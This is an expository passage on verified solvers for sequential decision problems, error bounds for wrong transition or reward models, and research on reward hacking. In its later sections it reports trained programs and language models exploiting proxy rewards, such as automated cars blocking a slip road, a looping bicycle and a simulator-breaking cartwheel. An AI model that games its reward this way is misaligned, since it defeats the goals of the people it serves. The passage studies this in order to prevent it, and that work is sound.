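Vajjha and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the best stationary policy in problems that never end. For a fixed horizon, they proved the Bellman equation without restricting policies to stationary ones. Their worked example is a turtle on a grid of 25 squares that, with probability 1/4, moves in the opposite direction to the one chosen. They proved that this example meets the definition of a Markov decision process, so all their theorems apply to it. They did not produce an efficient verified solver.

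Schäffeler and Abdulaziz gave machine-checked proofs for backward induction and for four methods that solve discounted problems without a last step. They also compared the resulting policies with a larger set of policies, which may randomise and depend on past states and actions.

Zhang's proof is about **reinforcement learning**, in which a program learns from experience instead of receiving the transition function. One of its two theorems covers Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it a little after every observed step. Zhang proves that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1, under conditions on how the states follow one another and how fast the corrections shrink. The theorem does not bound the error after any finite number of steps.

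| Development | What it proves | About which program |
|---|---|---|
| Botta and colleagues, Idris | backward induction maximises V over any fixed horizon, for every monotone measure | the program that users run |
| Vajjha and colleagues, Coq | value and policy iteration converge to the best stationary policy | mathematical definitions of the algorithms |
| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, Isabelle/HOL | backward induction is optimal, and the iterative methods are optimal or within a chosen distance of it | exported code with exact fractions |
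| Kohlen and colleagues, Isabelle/HOL | the computed bounds are correct | low-level floating-point code |
| Zhang, Lean | two learning methods converge with probability 1 | mathematical definitions of the algorithms |

### Problem sizes and running times

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested their solvers on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, some with millions of transitions. Each run had four hours and 4 GB of memory. For discounted problems, γ was 0.95 and the policy had to be within 0.05 of the optimum. Added up over all ten types of problem, the results for value iteration were:

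| Program | Problems solved, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| PRISM, an established unverified tool, floating point | 35 |
| Verified algorithm, exact fractions | 24 |
| Verified algorithm, floating point, no formal guarantee | 41 |
| Fast unverified program, then the verified one with exact fractions | 40 |

The combination in the last row works because the stopping rule for value iteration is valid from any starting values. The unverified program does nearly all the rounds, and the verified program starts from its results. If those results are good, one exact round is enough to certify the policy; otherwise the change in that round is too large and the verified program continues. A mistake in the unverified program can therefore waste time but not produce a false certificate. Backward induction over 50 steps can't be shortened this way, and the exact version solved 27 problems, compared with 40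 for the floating-point version.

These programs go through every state, which is impossible if a problem has too many. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) therefore verifies a method that uses the structure of the problem. Its example is a ring of computers, each working or broken. At every step, an operator restarts one computer or does nothing. With n computers there are 2ⁿ states, but whether a computer works at the next step depends only on its own condition, that of its neighbour on one side, and the operator's action. The method approximates the value of a state by a constant plus a fixed amount for each working computer.

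Finding these amounts requires solving a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. An unverified solver does this and also returns numbers that prove no better solution exists, so the verified program only has to check them. With 19 machines, 524,288 states and 20 actions, the whole computation took 92 seconds, 30 of them in the unverified solver. With 17 machines it took 58 seconds, although there were only a quarter as many states. Beyond 19 machines, the unverified solver could not find an exact solution.

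The resulting policy need not be optimal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that if the amounts stop changing, the estimated values differ from the best achievable ones by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change that one more round of value iteration would make. With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, this factor is 18.

### What an adviser can promise

According to Botta and colleagues, scientists who advise governments have no accountable contract with them, so decision makers do not know exactly what following the advice would guarantee. A provably optimal policy sequence could fill this gap by giving decision makers a rule for each step and a guarantee that, for the problem as specified, no other way of deciding is better given what is known at the time. When outcomes are uncertain, advisers should not replace these rules with a fixed list of actions.

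In the stochastic climate example, an adviser could promise that no rule has an expected total reward above 9.2 over three steps starting from Good, and that the recommended sequence achieves 9.2. The promise holds if the client can observe the state and the probabilities and rewards in the model are right. It does not cover the total the client actually receives.

Botta and colleagues are more worried about reward functions than about uncertain transitions, which they do not consider a serious obstacle in principle because the theory can handle them. Reward functions are rarely obvious in climate policy. Many modellers derive rewards from estimated costs and benefits, an approach that has drawn practical and ethical objections. An alternative is to list the states to avoid and give a reward of 0 for reaching one of them and 1 for reaching any other.

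Suppose this reward replaces the original one in the non-deterministic climate example, with Bad as the state to avoid. From Good, always choosing Low guarantees a total of n over n steps, which proves that the decision maker can keep the world out of Bad. From Bad, both actions have a worst-case total of 0, because the world may stay in Bad under either action. Backward induction may then return High, which makes recovery impossible. An adviser who uses such a reward therefore needs a second criterion for states from which the harm is no longer avoidable.

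In 2018, Botta and colleagues studied emission policies and found that uncertainty about carrying out decisions mattered most. They also found that uncertainty about what happens beyond a critical threshold tends to make early reductions less rewarding.

A change to the stochastic climate example shows how this might happen. With two steps left in Good, choosing High gains 0.2 immediately but lowers the expected later reward by 0.4, because the world may tip. Suppose there is an even chance that tipping has no lasting effect, and the decision maker learns whether it does before the last step. The expected later loss falls to 0.2, so Low is no longer better than High. A government should therefore ask whether the advice changes under other plausible assumptions about the threshold, and the adviser can answer by rerunning the same verified program with those assumptions.

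### The loss from approximate values

Suppose a program has estimated the value of every state in a discounted problem, and each estimate v(s) is within e of the best achievable value v*(s). In each state, the decision maker takes the action that looks best according to the estimates. The resulting policy is worth at most

2γe / (1 − γ)

less than an optimal one. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 19.8, or 198 times the error in the estimates.

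To prove this, let Q(a, v) be the expected reward of action a in state s plus γ times the expected value of the next state according to v. Let b be an optimal action and a the action that looks best.

1. Q(b, v*) = v*(s), and v is nowhere more than e below v*, so Q(b, v) ≥ v*(s) − γe.
2. Since a looks at least as good as b, Q(a, v) ≥ v*(s) − γe.
3. Since v is nowhere more than e above v*, Q(a, v*) ≥ v*(s) − 2γe.

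Taking a once and acting optimally afterwards therefore loses at most 2γe. But the decision maker keeps using the estimates. If L is the largest loss from doing so in any state, then L ≤ 2γe + γL, where 2γe covers the present step and γL covers the later ones. Solving for L gives the bound.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a tenant can leave a flat for free or stay for a fee of 0.198 per step, with γ = 0.99 and no other rewards. The best achievable value is 0 both inside and outside, because the tenant can leave for free. If the estimated values are 0.1 inside and −0.1 outside, staying appears to be worth −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.099, and leaving appears to be worth the same, 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.099. The tenant may therefore stay forever and pay a discounted total of 0.198 / (1 − 0.99) = 19.8.

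The loss is often much smaller than the bound. In the climate example with γ = 0.9, Low still looks best in both states even if each estimate is wrong by 4, so nothing is lost. The bound for e = 4 is 72, more than twice the total value of starting in Good. A decision maker who knows how much better the best action is than the others can therefore give a tighter guarantee than the general formula gives.

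The program cannot measure e, unlike the change per round in the stopping rule for value iteration, so the user needs some other argument to bound e.

### The loss from a wrong transition function

Now suppose that all computations are exact, but high emissions in Good tip the world into Bad with probability 0.5 rather than the 0.2 assumed in the stochastic climate example. The computed sequence, which chooses Low, Low and High from Good, has an expected total of 3 + 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, while always choosing Low still yields 9. The proof remains valid for the model it was given, in which the computed sequence earns 9.2 and no sequence earns more.

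A smaller error would have done no harm, because the computed sequence is optimal for every tipping probability from 0.17 to 0.25. One can check this by repeating backward induction with different probabilities. An adviser can report such a range along with the policy. If the plausible values extend beyond it, the methods described earlier for uncertain transition probabilities may be more suitable.

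The **simulation lemma** bounds the effect of such errors on the value of a given policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and for every state and action the model's probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most d. Each value then lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). At a single step, shifting a probability of d from one outcome to another changes the expected value by at most dR/(1 − γ). If D is the largest resulting difference between the policy's true value and its value in the model, then D ≤ dR/(1 − γ) + γD, so

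D ≤ dR / (1 − γ)².

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a proof along these lines. The square appears because an error can occur at every step and affect all later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards are less serious in this respect because they don't change which states follow.

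With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an error of only one percentage point, d = 0.01, the bound is 100. This is also the highest value any policy can have, so the lemma guarantees nothing. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves on it with a bound that grows less than proportionally with d and cannot be tightened further. One can see why this is possible by imagining that the true process and the model run side by side. At each step they can stay together with probability at least 0.99, and their rewards differ only after they separate. Adding up the discounted differences gives at most

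dR / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)],

which is about 50 here. A one-point error in the probabilities could thus still account for half of the largest possible value.

The lemma is about evaluating one policy, while the decision maker wants to know how much is lost by choosing with the wrong model. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) shows that this loss is at most twice the largest evaluation error. The argument splits the loss into three differences, which are easy to follow in the climate example:

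- The true value of always choosing Low minus its value in the model is 9 − 9 = 0.
- Its value in the model minus that of the computed sequence is 9 − 9.2 = −0.2.
- The computed sequence's value in the model minus its true value is 9.2 − 8 = 1.2.

The differences add up to the loss of 1. The middle difference can never be positive, because the computed sequence is optimal in the model. Each of the others is at most the largest evaluation error. Here the loss arises entirely because the model overestimates the value of the computed sequence. The model gives the correct value for always choosing Low, because it is wrong only about an action that always choosing Low never uses.

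For the same reason, a model can look accurate on past data and still lead to a bad choice. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for models learned from the records of an earlier policy. Its bound depends on both the model's error and how much the new policy differs from the earlier one. If everyone has always chosen Low in Good, the records contain no evidence about how often High moves the world from Good to Bad, however many years they cover.

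## What an optimal policy for the wrong reward is worth

A model can correctly predict what every action leads to and still misrepresent what the decision maker wants. The **true reward** is the reward function that expresses what the decision maker wants, and the **proxy reward** is the one the modeller wrote into the problem. Backward induction maximises the proxy. The **regret** of the resulting policy sequence is the best achievable score under the true reward minus the sequence's score under the true reward. Regret can be zero even if the two reward functions differ everywhere.

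### Changes that do no harm

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the expected total and the minimum total by that number, so the ranking of policy sequences by either measure stays the same. The factor has to be the same for all rewards. A modeller who enters income in euros and costs in cents makes costs a hundred times as important. With other measures, the ranking can change even when the factor is the same. Under the entropic risk measure, doubling all rewards has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the aversion to risk.

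If every course of events has n steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds nc to every total and doesn't change which policy is best. It can change which is best if the decision maker can end the process early. In the earlier example with the states Start, A, B and C, suppose the decision maker may take the 10 in the first step and stop. Stopping then gives a total of 10, while the best two-step plan gives 7. A bonus of 5 for each step taken raises these totals to 15 and 17, so the two-step plan becomes better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions generated by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer courses of events. A single bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which course is best.

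A less obvious harmless change is **potential-based shaping**, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced to help programs that learn from rewards. The modeller gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a course of events, the potentials in between cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

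The potential of the starting state is the same for every policy sequence, but the potential of the final state varies because the policies influence where the process ends. With a discount factor γ, the modeller adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, and the final-state term becomes γⁿΦ(sₙ). This term vanishes if the problem never ends and the potential is bounded. With a fixed horizon it remains, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the shaped total is then a different problem from maximising the original one.

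The stochastic climate example shows the effect if we treat its rewards as the true ones, so that Low, Low, High is optimal from Good. A modeller adds 2 when the world moves from Bad to Good and subtracts 2 when it tips from Good into Bad, which corresponds to Φ(Good) = 2 and Φ(Bad) = 0. At the last step, tipping can no longer affect later rewards, but the penalty still applies. High in Good is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (0 − 2) = 2.8, while Low is still worth 3. Backward induction returns Low at all three steps, for a true score of 9 instead of 9.2.

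Setting the potential to zero after the last step fixes this. Both actions in Good then lose 2 at that step, so Low is worth 1, High is worth 1.2, and High is best again. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same rule for states in which an episode ends. The potential may also depend on the number of steps left, since the terms still cancel. With k steps left and a potential of −kc in every state, shaping adds c per step, so the constant bonus is a special case of shaping.

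Bonuses that are not differences of potentials can lead a program to learn the wrong behavior. One program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal ended up riding in a loop, collecting a bonus each time around. If the bonus is a difference of potentials and there is no discounting, a loop that returns to the same state earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses without this form.

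The most helpful potential is the optimal value function. In the stochastic climate example, with three steps left in Good, Low is worth 9.2 and High 8.68, so the optimal value is 9.2. Shaping with the optimal values makes the expected immediate reward 9.2 − 9.2 = 0 for Low and 8.68 − 9.2 = −0.52 for High, and someone who looked only at the present step would then act optimally. Although nobody knows these values before solving the problem, a rough guess can speed up learning. Many current programs revise their guess as they learn, but the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

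Ng and colleagues also claim that any change to the rewards other than positive rescaling and shaping may make the computed policy suboptimal, unless one assumes something about the transition function. If one knows the transition function, more changes are harmless, such as lowering the reward of an action that is never best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

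### The climate example with a wrong reward

Suppose the stochastic climate example is right except that the true reward for high emissions that leave the world in Good is 2, as in the non-deterministic version. At the last step in Good, High has a true expected reward of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 3 for Low. The true optimal policy is to choose Low throughout, which is worth 9 over three steps from Good.

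With a proxy reward of 4, backward induction returns Low, Low, High, as before. The true score of this sequence is 3 + 3 + 1.6 = 7.6, so the regret is 1.4.

With a proxy reward of 6, the comparisons in Good are:

| Steps left | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |
| 2 | 3 + 4.8 = 7.8 | 0.8 × (6 + 4.8) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 8.88 |
| 3 | 3 + 8.88 = 11.88 | 0.8 × (6 + 8.88) + 0.2 × 2.76 = 12.456 |

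Low is still the better action in Bad, and 1.2 and 2.76 are the best values there with one and two steps left. Backward induction now returns High at every step in Good. Under the true reward, this policy sequence is worth 1.6 from Good with one step left and 0.8 × (2 + 1.6) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.12 with two. From Bad with two steps left it is worth 2.44, so its true score over three steps is 0.8 × (2 + 3.12) + 0.2 × 2.44 = 4.584.

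Both results are consistent with the proof. The computed policy sequence has a proxy score of 12.456, and no sequence has a higher one. But the computed sequence's true score is about half the highest achievable true score.

The next table compares four sequences, all of which choose Low in Bad. The last column gives the range in which the proxy reward for High reaching Good must fall for backward induction to return each sequence.

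| Actions in Good | Score with a proxy reward of 6 | True score | Returned if the proxy reward is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Low, Low | 9 | 9 | below 3.75 |
| Low, Low, High | 10.8 | 7.6 | between 3.75 and about 4.31 |
| Low, High, High | 11.88 | 6.12 | between about 4.31 and 4.91 |
| High, High, High | 12.456 | 4.584 | above about 4.91 |

Going down the table, the proxy score rises and the true score falls. Someone with the proxy of 6 who tried only a few sequences might settle for Low, Low, High, which is suboptimal for the proxy. Its true score is still 3.016 higher than that of the proxy-optimal sequence.

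The last column also shows that regret can jump as the error grows. The proxy can overstate the reward for High in Good by up to 1.75 with no regret, because Low stays best. If it overstates the reward by 1.8, the last action changes and regret rises to 1.4. Understating the reward never causes regret, because High in Good is not truly optimal at any step.

### A bound when every error is small

Suppose that the proxy reward is within e of the true reward for every state, action and next state. Then the regret over n steps is at most

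2ne.

A total is the sum of n rewards, so its proxy value is off by at most ne, and so is the proxy value of an average of totals. The rest of the proof is the same as for a wrong transition function. The proxy score is at most ne too low for the truly optimal sequence and at most ne too high for the computed one, and the computed one has at least as high a proxy score. The argument also works for the minimum, because changing every total by at most ne changes the smallest total by at most ne. In a discounted problem that never ends, 1/(1 − γ) replaces n, whereas the corresponding bounds for transition errors can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

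The regret can be as large as the bound. Suppose a decision maker chooses n times between two actions whose true rewards are 5 and 3, and the proxy gives both a reward of 4, so it is off by 1 for each action. The actions tie under the proxy, so backward induction may select the worse one at every step, for a total regret of 2n.

When the horizon is fixed, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is optimal, so we can often tighten the bound. If all the errors lie between a and b, subtracting their midpoint leaves errors of at most (b − a)/2 in size, so the regret is at most n(b − a). With the proxy of 6 in the climate example, the errors lie between 0 and 4, and the bound falls from 24 to 12. The actual regret is 9 − 4.584 = 4.416.

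As with the wrong tipping probability earlier, the loss arises because the proxy overstates the value of the sequence that backward induction picks. That sequence is worth 12.456 under the proxy reward but only 4.584 under the true reward.

### Why a small average error is not enough

People who estimate a reward function from data usually know its average error but not its largest error. Suppose a decision maker uses such an estimate to choose once among 1,000 actions. The estimate is exact for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 1. The remaining action is worth 0, but its estimated reward is 10. The average error is only 10/1,000 = 0.01, yet the action that is optimal under the estimate is the one with the error, so the decision maker gets 0 instead of 1.

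Maximising a proxy reward tends to favour actions whose rewards are overstated, because an error of that kind is one way for a proxy reward to be high. If one action in a thousand had such an error, a decision maker choosing at random would select it about once in a thousand times.

An average error does imply a bound on regret. If the average over 1,000 actions is a, no single error can exceed 1,000a, so the regret of a single choice is at most 2,000a. This bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.5 only if the average error is at most 0.00025. The average must be smaller still when there are more actions, and a problem with several steps has an error to control for every action in every state.

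The data may also contain some actions more often than others. If an action makes up a share p of the data, an average error of a still allows an error of a/p for that action. An action that never occurs can have any error, so no fixed average error is small enough for all data sets. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that optimising a policy against a learned reward changes the distribution of situations. The same change causes difficulty for a transition function learned from an earlier policy's records.

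### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a proxy reward is safe to optimise to any degree. It uses **reward hacking** to mean that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results under the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are **hackable** if some policy has a higher expected total than another under the proxy but a lower expected total under the true reward. Otherwise they are **unhackable**, and raising the expected total under the proxy never lowers it under the true reward.

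In the paper's main example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

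This changes if the robot may randomize. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected proxy reward is 2 × 5/12, or about 0.83, and its expected true reward is 3 × 5/12, or 1.25. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 under both. Switching from the randomized policy to cleaning only the attic would therefore raise the robot's expected proxy reward and lower its expected true reward.

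Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this nearly always happens, because an expected total is linear in **visit frequencies**. If f(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, the policy's expected total is Σ r(s, a) f(s, a), where r(s, a) is the expected reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. Choosing one policy with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ gives the average of their visit frequencies, weighted by those probabilities. The expected total under any reward function is therefore the same weighted average of the two policies' totals.

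The proof is short for policies that may begin with such a coin toss. Suppose the pair of rewards is unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. Among those with the highest proxy score, take the one with the highest true score. A policy with a higher true score would need a lower proxy score, and the pair would be hackable. Similarly, some policy is worst under both.
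2. Follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both scores rise in a straight line from their lowest to their highest value.
3. Any other policy has the same proxy score as this mixture for some λ = α, and the same true score for some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable.
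4. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

For cleaning only the attic, α is 1/2 and β is 1/3, and 5/12 is halfway between them. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result with a different argument for stationary policies, whose actions cannot depend on an earlier coin toss.

The theorem shows that if two reward functions are unhackable, they rank all policies identically unless one of them ranks all policies as equal. The paper's abstract states this too strongly, saying that one of the two must be constant. A true reward and twice that reward are unhackable, and neither need be constant. The harmless changes described earlier preserve the whole ranking, so they produce unhackable proxies, but any other informative proxy is hackable.

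This result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that hardly randomise, but it does not hold for a finite set of policies. For the set of all deterministic policies, for example, there is always an unhackable proxy that is informative and ranks the policies differently from the true reward, by breaking a tie or creating one. There may be little choice of such proxies, however. A problem with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 orders, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these. In each of the 12, a proxy can make exactly one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

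A decision maker who uses backward induction can be satisfied with less. It is enough that the proxy's optimum is truly optimal, and hackable proxies can meet this condition. In the climate example, suppose the proxy reward for High reaching Good is 3.5 instead of the true 2. Backward induction still returns Low throughout. Yet the pair is hackable, as two poor plans over two steps from Good show:

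| Plan | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| High, then High in Good and Low in Bad | 5.28 | 3.12 |
| High, then Low in Good and High in Bad | 5.2 | 4 |

The definition is meant for learning programs, which may stop at any policy and often do not find the best one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict even for these programs, because a proxy counts as hackable if any elaborate behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true score, including one that no program would come across by chance. For example, they doubt that a robot would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

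### Proxies that fit familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too strict to describe the proxies people use in practice. They also find that a uniform bound on the error, like e above, often fails because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

Their alternative starts from a **base policy**, such as the way people currently drive. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true score than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for the proxy. The definition excludes reward functions unrelated to the goal and does not treat every shortfall from the optimum as hacking.

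In their traffic example, the true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go together with shorter commutes. But a program controlling a few automated cars can raise the average speed by stopping them on the slip road. Motorway traffic then never slows down for merging cars, but the commuters on the slip road never arrive.

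Optimising a proxy can give a poor outcome even when the proxy correlates highly with the true reward. In the example with 1,000 actions, if the true values of the 999 actions without the error are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.65 under a base policy that picks an action at random, and 1 under a base policy that never takes the action with the error. In both cases, optimising the proxy yields a true reward of 0, compared with about 0.5 under the base policy. Correlation alone therefore guarantees nothing about the optimum, but Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a guarantee by also penalising departures from the base policy.

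### When errors help a learning program

All these results judge a proxy by the policies it ranks highly, not by how a program gets to them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that for a learning program the route matters too. They study **policy gradient** methods, which developers commonly use to train language models and which gradually make outputs with high rewards more likely. In the simplest case, a program keeps a number for each output y that determines its probability π(y), and changes that number at the rate

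π(y) × (reward of y − current average reward).

Errors on outputs with rewards below the current average usually do little harm, because these outputs lose probability anyway. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because the factor π(y) is tiny. However, the guarantee for improbable outputs weakens as training goes on, because the maximum initial probability it allows an output to have shrinks exponentially with training time.

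Some errors in the proxy even help. In one of the paper's simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the mediocre output starts with probability 0.1 and the best with 0.001 (both probabilities are invented). The average reward is then −0.818, so the mediocre output's number grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.618, about 89 times as fast as the best output's. The program settles on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output's number grows, and the program reaches the best output sooner.

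Understating the mediocre output's reward makes no difference to backward induction, which finds the best output at once under the true reward. Overstating a reward is more dangerous for it than for a learner. Like any exact method, it compares all actions, including those a learner would almost never try, so a single overstated reward is enough to mislead it.

Shang and colleagues tested whether ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, predicts the result of training. Ranking accuracy is the share of cases in which the model scores the answer people prefer above the alternatives. They trained four language models, each with about one to three billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each, and used another reward model in place of the true reward. A version of the measure that ignores errors that are probably harmless usually predicted the true improvement better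 than plain accuracy did. Still, no version's correlation with the true improvement reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

In another experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial rewards sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work.

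### Experiments with exact solutions

**Goodhart's law** is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in sequential decision problems small enough to solve by value iteration. They generated grids, trees and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward in different proportions. They varied how strongly the policy optimised each proxy, from choosing actions at random to choosing the best actions for that proxy, and recorded the policy's true reward at each level.

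In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, fully optimising the proxy gave a lower true score than stopping at some earlier point, counting drops of any size. Because the rewards were random, this percentage does not indicate how often proxies designed by people would fail.

A choice among three actions, invented here, shows how a true score can rise and then fall:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
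| x | 0 | 0 |
| y | 5 | 5 |
| z | 6 | 3 |

Choosing at random has a true score of 8/3, or about 2.67. One way to optimise gradually is to give each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is its proxy reward, and to lower α over time. At α = 2, the policy rarely chooses x, and its true score is about 3.64. As α approaches 0, the policy shifts from y to z, and its true score falls to 3.

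Karwowski and colleagues explain such cases geometrically. The visit frequencies of all policies form a convex body with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. In the example with three actions, the body is a triangle with one corner per action. Moving from the centre in the direction of the proxy also raises the true score, because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. The path reaches an edge of the triangle when x has probability 0, y has 5/11 and z has 6/11, where the true score is about 3.91. From there, the proxy score can rise only by moving along the edge towards z, which lowers the true score.

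When the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller, the path is less likely to turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. This agrees with the experiments, in which proxies closer to the true reward failed less often. Karwowski and colleagues also report that the drop in true reward was less severe when the policy was shortsighted. They use the geometry to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy.

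### Experiments with trained programs

An earlier set of experiments used problems too large to solve exactly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They distinguished proxies that weight the right goals wrongly, measure a goal by the wrong quantity, or cover only part of the area that matters. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy.

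For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks became larger, abruptly in four of the five. On the motorway, small networks let the automated cars merge, while larger ones stopped them. In most tasks, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation even after training. In one version of Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

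Laidlaw and colleagues used three of the same simulators, a small grid world and a language model trained on a reward learned from human preferences. They compared the true scores of the base policy, a policy trained on the proxy and, where possible, a policy trained on the true reward. These are the medians of five runs:

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
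|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy produced a worse result than the base policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues picked known cases of reward hacking to test their definition, so the table does not show how common such failures are.

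None of these trained policies has been proven optimal. If a trained policy has a higher proxy score and a lower true score than the base policy, then the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The optimal policy for the proxy might still be better or worse by the true reward. The table therefore shows that reward hacking occurred, but not that the proxies are hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which refers to an optimal policy.

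A good result is even harder to interpret, because the program may not have found the policy that exploits the proxy. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot. Researchers had studied it widely before better optimisation produced a cartwheel, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

The experiments also depend on which reward the researchers called the true one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that put more weight on the cost of insulin. For the language model, a larger reward model represented what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that a program could exploit it too, given enough optimisation.

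## Guarantees that allow for an uncertain reward

A decision maker who expects the proxy reward to be wrong can look for a policy sequence that does acceptably well under many reward functions. Any proof about such a sequence needs an assumption that links the true reward to something the decision maker has, such as a list of candidate rewards, a probability distribution over rewards, a policy that people already trust, or people's answers to questions.

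### A list of candidate rewards

Suppose the decision maker in the stochastic climate example knows only that High emissions are worth 2, 4 or 6 when they leave the world in Good. The table gives the scores of four policy sequences over three steps, starting from Good. All four choose Low in Bad.

| Actions in Good | Score if worth 2 | Score if worth 4 | Score if worth 6 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
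|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Low, Low | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.456 |
| Low, Low, High | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 1.656 |
| Low, High, High | 6.12 | 9 | 11.88 | 6.12 | 2.88 |
| High, High, High | 4.584 | 8.52 | 12.456 | 4.584 | 4.416 |

The **max-min** criterion picks the sequence whose worst-case score is highest. That sequence is Low at every step, and it guarantees a score of at least 9. The **minimax regret** criterion picks the sequence whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far its score falls below what someone who knew the true reward could achieve. That sequence is Low, Low, High, and its regret is never more than 1.656. Randomising the second step, by choosing High with probability 0.1, lowers the largest regret to 1.548.

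Adding 8 to the list as a fourth candidate doesn't change the max-min choice, which is still Low throughout because the worst case is still 2. The minimax-regret choice changes to Low, High, High, because the cautious sequences would now miss out on too much if the answer were 8. A far-fetched candidate can therefore lead a decision maker who uses minimax regret to choose a bolder sequence.

Both guarantees require the true reward to be on the list. If the list contains only 4 and 6, max-min picks Low, Low, High and guarantees a score of at least 9.2, but the sequence scores 7.6 if the true value is 2. The list may also vary one reward when the error is in another. If the true reward for Low emissions that keep the world in Good is 1 instead of 3, choosing Low throughout scores 3, although the guarantee was 9.

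### Computing the two criteria

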